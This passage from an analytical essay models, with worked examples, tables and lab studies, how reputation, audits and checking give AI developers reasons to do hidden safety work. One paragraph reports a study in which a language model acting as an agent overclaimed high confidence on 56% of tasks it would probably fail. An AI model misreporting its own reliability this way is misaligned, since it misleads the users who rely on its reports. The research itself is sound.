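3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

The left side is the value of earning 3 every year, and the right side is the value of earning 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Most companies value next year's income at far more than half of this year's, so the threat should work.

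The threat is much weaker if the deployer sees only failures. Suppose it trusts the developer until the first failure and never again. Let *A* be the advantage of being trusted, meaning how much more a trusted developer's future is worth than a distrusted one's. A trusted developer earns 2 more this year and, if it does the work, keeps its advantage with a probability of 95%:

*A* = 2 + 0.95δ*A*, so *A* = 2 / (1 − 0.95δ).

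Skipping the work saves 2 and raises the chance of losing the advantage by 20 percentage points. The developer therefore does the work if

0.20 × δ*A* ≥ 2, which means δ*A* ≥ 10.

This is the minimum penalty of 10 from the section on payment by results, but here it takes the form of lost business for the developer. Substituting the formula for *A* gives 2δ ≥ 10 − 9.5δ, so δ must be at least 10 / 11.5, or about 0.87.

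A company that wants a 10% yearly return values a guaranteed dollar next year at about $0.91 today. But δ must also account for the chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason, such as the deployer dropping the product. If that chance is more than about 4% a year, δ falls below 0.87 and the developer skips the work.

A known end date is worse still. If both companies know they will stop dealing after five years, the developer has nothing to lose in the fifth year and skips the work. The deployer expects this and pays only 1 that year whatever happened before, so the developer has nothing to lose in the fourth year either. By backward induction, the arrangement fails from the start.

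The price matters here, unlike in a single deal. If the companies share the gains equally, the price is 3.5 and the developer earns 1.5 a year while trusted and 0.5 after losing that trust. Trust is then worth only 1 a year to the developer, and δ must be at least 0.95 if the deployer sees only failures. A deployer that bargains hard may therefore get less safety work. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued similarly in 1981 that a price above cost gives a seller something to lose.

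### Why honest developers sometimes lose trust

A developer that always does the safety work still has a failure in 5% of years. If the deployer permanently stops trusting it after one failure, the developer has a 40% chance of losing that trust within ten years.

If the arrangement works, the developer does the safety work every year, so any failure is bad luck and gives the deployer no reason to suspect cheating. The deployer must still penalize failures, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to keep doing the work. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter described the same pattern in cartels, where a price war can follow a drop in demand even though no member broke the agreement. A real deployer is also unsure what kind of developer it has, which gives it a second reason to penalize failures.

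Withdrawing trust is wasteful because it cuts the companies' joint gain from 3 a year to 1, whereas a cash penalty at least goes to the deployer. The deployer can limit the waste by eventually forgiving the developer, but the distrust must last long enough to make skipping safety work unprofitable. If δ is 0.95, that takes at least nine years. The developer will probably offer a discount for a fresh start well before then, and if deployers usually accept such offers, the threat of lost trust will no longer deter developers from skipping the work.

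*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how excuses for failure undermine honesty in a related setting. An AI agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. If she does it herself, she learns nothing about the agent. If she believed that every agent reported honestly, she would treat a failure after a high-confidence report as an honest mistake, so the agent would lose nothing by overclaiming. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in the paper's two-period game.

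They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegating. Most of this loss occurs because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs, and even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not recover that part of the loss.

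### What weakens a reputation

The table shows how large δ must be in several versions of the example.

| Version | The deployer always finds out | It sees only failures |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| The companies share the gains equally | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| A distrusted developer loses the customer to a rival | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The deployer needs an extra year to react | 0.71 | 0.90 |
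| Failures are fifty times rarer and fifty times more harmful | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Having more suppliers has two opposite effects. A deployer with a trustworthy alternative can leave altogether, which lowers the figure from 0.87 to 0.80. But competition also pushes prices down, and if the price falls from 5 to 4, a trusted developer earns only 2 and the figure returns to 0.87. If no other model can do the job, the deployer may have to keep paying the old price even after it stops trusting the developer, in which case the developer loses no money by losing that trust.

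Deployers have more alternatives than they used to. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured market concentration among companies that sell access to language models. The index is the sum of the squares of their percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. It fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized suppliers to about five.

Having alternatives helps only if the deployer can switch. Individuals apparently can. In the survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of respondents used two or more AI models, though they were probably more interested in technology than most people. Companies are likely to be slower. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists the cost of moving and the testing a customer has already done among the influences on demand for a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence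 Capital* (2026) makes the same point about large companies that have built a model into their systems, but this is an informed guess, not a measurement, because its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for buyers who want to be able to switch. The fourth row of the table shows the cost of switching slowly, assuming that the deployer keeps paying 5 for a year after it has lost trust.

Some customers seem willing to pay a premium that gives a developer something to lose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price and concluded that many users pay extra for quality or stability. But these are qualities that users notice, unlike most safety work.

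Frequent model changes make future dealings less certain. If a deployer has a 20% chance each year of moving to another developer's better model, then at a 10% return the discount factor δ is only about 0.73. Switching to the same developer's next model does less damage because the relationship continues, but it makes the developer's record harder to interpret. No model stays in use for the thirteen failure-free years that a deployer would need to be 95% confident in the safety work. The deployer therefore has to rely on the company's record across models, which is good evidence only if the company works in much the same way from one model to the next.

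A bad record does not constrain a seller who can abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies AI agents that sell services under identities they can easily replace. It treats reputation as capital and distinguishes its level from its maturity, since a perfect score from three customers is worth less than one from three thousand. A better reputation attracts more business, so the agent has more to lose but can also gain more from a single act of cheating.

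In the worked example, suppose the deployer always detects cheating, but a developer can return under a new name and regain full trust after one year at the low price. Cheating then gains the developer 2 this year and loses it 2 next year, so any developer that prefers money sooner will cheat. If regaining trust takes two years, δ must be at least 0.62 to deter cheating. Changing names is easy for an anonymous reseller but hard for a well-known developer. Gatta and colleagues consider adding a bond, though this also makes honest work more expensive.

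The last row of the table covers rare disasters. For reputation to protect against them, a developer would have to value next year's income at 99.7% of this year's, which no ordinary company does. So when a developer has only one customer, reputation gives almost no protection against rare disasters.

A large customer base can change this, because the developer risks losing every customer. Suppose fifty deployers use the same model, the safety work still costs 2 in total, and one failure makes all fifty stop trusting the developer. The developer then earns 248 a year while trusted and 50 afterwards. The required δ falls from 0.87 to about 0.05, and in the version with rare disasters it falls to about 0.72. The calculation probably understates the cost of safety work for a widely used model. It also assumes that all the deployers hear about the failure and can react to it. If a failure harms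 only one deployer and the others never hear about it, the developer loses one customer out of fifty.

### Trust as occasional checking

So far the deployer has only waited for evidence, but it can also pay to check on the developer, and do so less often as its trust grows. Perret and colleagues studied this kind of trust between partners who face the same choices. *Trust or Check?* (March 2026), by Bashir and colleagues, extends this work to users and developers, who face different choices.

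In their model, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The user follows one of five strategies:

- **Always adopt:** use the system every time and never check.
- **Never adopt:** avoid the system and never check.
- **Tit-for-tat:** start by using the system, check every round, and use it again only if the developer was safe in the last round.
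- **Trust after evidence:** play tit-for-tat until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then keep using the system and check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds unsafe behaviour, go back to tit-for-tat.
- **Distrust after evidence:** play tit-for-tat until the developer has been unsafe three times in a row, then stop using the system and check only a quarter of the time. If a check finds safe behaviour, go back to tit-for-tat.

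A safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 whenever the user adopts its system. Being safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and being unsafe lowers it by the amount of a punishment if the user adopts. The table gives average payoffs per round when a check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.5 and the punishment is only 0.1.

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
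|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trust after evidence | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrust after evidence | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer does better than a safe one with users who always adopt, because the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety. It does much worse with users who check, because they leave after the first round. If the remaining users check at least sometimes, being unsafe is the better strategy only once about 89% of users adopt without checking. A small minority of users who check can therefore protect the rest. But each of them would be better off leaving the checks to someone else, as with the deployers sharing an audit.

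Bashir and colleagues then let users and developers copy whoever is doing better. Three outcomes can last:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems. This can last whenever unsafe systems harm their users.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their systems. This can last if unsafe systems still do users some good and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody uses their systems. This can last if the punishment is larger than the cost of safety.

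In simulations with a weak punishment of 0.1, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, users stopped checking once developers behaved well, developers then became unsafe, and users started checking again, after which the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

However, low-cost checks alone don't guarantee lasting safety. In the mathematical analysis, a population in which developers are safe and users keep checking is never stable, because a user who stops checking avoids the cost. Bashir and colleagues therefore conclude that for AI to be safe and widely used, punishment must exceed the cost of safety, and users must be able to afford at least occasional checks.

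Results were less fragile when users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. They kept trying different strategies, so some users always kept checking. In one version with a lot of experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe when checking lowered a user's payoff by 2, half the value of a safe system.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out partial visibility of incidents, since a check always reveals whether the developer was safe. In the worked example, seeing only failures raised the required δ from 0.50 to 0.87, so partial visibility would probably make safe development harder to sustain here too. The model also requires a developer to be safe or unsafe throughout, so a developer can't behave well for three rounds and then exploit the user's trust. Leaving out this strategy makes reducing checks look less risky than it is.

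### Language models as the players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a similar game with three roles. The user decided whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to follow safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. Following the rules lowered the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fined an unsafe developer 1.5 if the user adopted its system. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in some games and Mistral Large played them in others.

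In single-round games, letting users base their decision to trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects with the two models. With GPT-4o, users mostly refused to trust without this option, but trust and compliance became common when they had it. With Mistral Large, trust and compliance were common without the option, but when users had it, they refused to trust, developers broke the rules and regulators let them.

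The models also differed over ten rounds. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but less over time, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell and then recovered.

Since both models faced the same payoffs, these results are better evidence about the models than about AI regulation. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that training data influenced the models' choices, and they compare choosing a model to choosing participants for a human experiment. Such simulations are cheap to run and can help identify which details of a game change behaviour. They may also help to predict what AI agents will do when companies let them negotiate or buy things. The simulations aren't evidence of how companies behave, and both models tested here date from 2024.

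### Experiments with buyers and sellers

Experiments with people provide better evidence because the participants had real money at stake. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) put 629 people, mostly students in Zurich, into 37 small markets. Each market had seven buyers and ten sellers and usually lasted fifteen rounds. A buyer offered a price and asked for a certain quality, but a seller who accepted could deliver any quality from 1 to 9. Higher quality cost the seller more.

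The buyer saw only a result worth either 100 or 10, not the quality itself. The chance of the good result was 10% at quality 1 and 90% at quality 9, so even the best sellers sometimes looked bad, as a careful developer does when its model fails.

Before the experiment began, some buyers saw a real example, from an earlier experiment, of sellers rewarding high prices with high quality. The others saw an example of sellers delivering low quality at any price. The researchers also varied how well buyers and sellers could enforce their agreements. The table gives the average quality sellers delivered.

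| Enforcement | Trusting buyers | Distrustful buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: buyers can break their price promises, and nobody can recognize earlier partners | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Medium: buyers must pay the price they promised | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong: buyers must pay and can also recognize earlier sellers | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Under weak enforcement, buyers promised high prices but kept their promises in only about one deal in eight, so sellers stopped responding to the promises. Medium enforcement let buyers make believable offers. Some sellers delivered good quality in return for high prices, but others took the money and delivered the minimum. High prices were therefore unprofitable for buyers, and trusting buyers gradually lowered them.

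When buyers could recognize sellers, they could look for the reliable ones. Trusting buyers started with a fairly high price and raised it for sellers who produced good results. A bad result made a buyer 28 percentage points more likely to drop the seller. Distrustful buyers offered so little that reliable sellers never had a reason to show they were reliable, so the buyers' low expectations came true. The trusting buyers' expectations roughly matched those of the sellers, who had seen no example, so their trust wasn't naive.

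Quality fell only in the last few rounds, whereas backward induction predicts low quality from the beginning. In a 25-round version of the game, quality fell later.

In another version, every buyer could see all the sellers' results. Even distrustful buyers then received about the same quality as trusting buyers had without the public record. This supports sharing records of failures among deployers, although they may not want to publish their own accidents.

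### When the seller's costs are private

A deployer often doesn't know what safety work costs the developer, so it can't tell whether a high price is fair. Herz, Schmutzler and Volk (2019), in *Cooperation and Mistrust in Relational Contracts*, tested whether such ignorance damages a relationship. They paired 244 participants, again mainly Zurich students, for fifteen rounds. The buyer paid first, and the seller then chose a quality from 1 to 10. Half of the sellers had high costs and half had low. Some buyers knew their seller's costs, while others had only what the seller told them.

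Two thirds of the low-cost sellers claimed to have high costs. The buyers expected about that much lying, yet they paid as if the claims were true. When sellers did have high costs, average quality was about the same whether buyers knew the costs (5.4) or not (5.6). Low-cost sellers who lied earned no more than those who told the truth, because quality was lower in the liars' relationships. Lying did not necessarily cause the lower quality, since the liars may have been worse partners to begin with.

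In a second experiment with 252 other participants, the seller delivered first and the buyer then decided what to pay. Buyers who didn't know the costs now paid less for extra quality, but high-cost sellers delivered similar quality. In both experiments, private information about costs affected how buyers and sellers split the gains more than it affected the total. But buyers saw the exact quality after every round, so the experiments don't show what happens when the safety work itself is hidden.

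### From students to companies

*The Causal Effect of Trust* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the market experiment, acknowledges that laboratory results may not apply elsewhere. Participants earned about 48 Swiss francs for two and a half hours. The same doubt applies to results from online studies that pay participants small amounts.

The comparisons between conditions probably apply to companies better than the numbers do. A company that can recognize its earlier suppliers has the same opportunity as a student to reward the good ones. But an average quality of 5.5 depends on how many participants like to return a favour, and nobody knows how that compares with the share of such companies. Reputation may matter more to a company than to a student because a company can keep records and plan for decades, but it may matter less to a manager who cancels a safety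 test this quarter and could leave before anything goes wrong.

The biggest difference is in feedback. In the Zurich markets, a good result was nine times as likely at the highest quality as at the lowest, and buyers got a new result every few minutes. In the worked example, a year without a failure is only 1.3 times as likely with the safety work as without it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to faults that a deployer soon notices, such as slow or plainly wrong answers, than to the rare failures that much safety work is meant to prevent.
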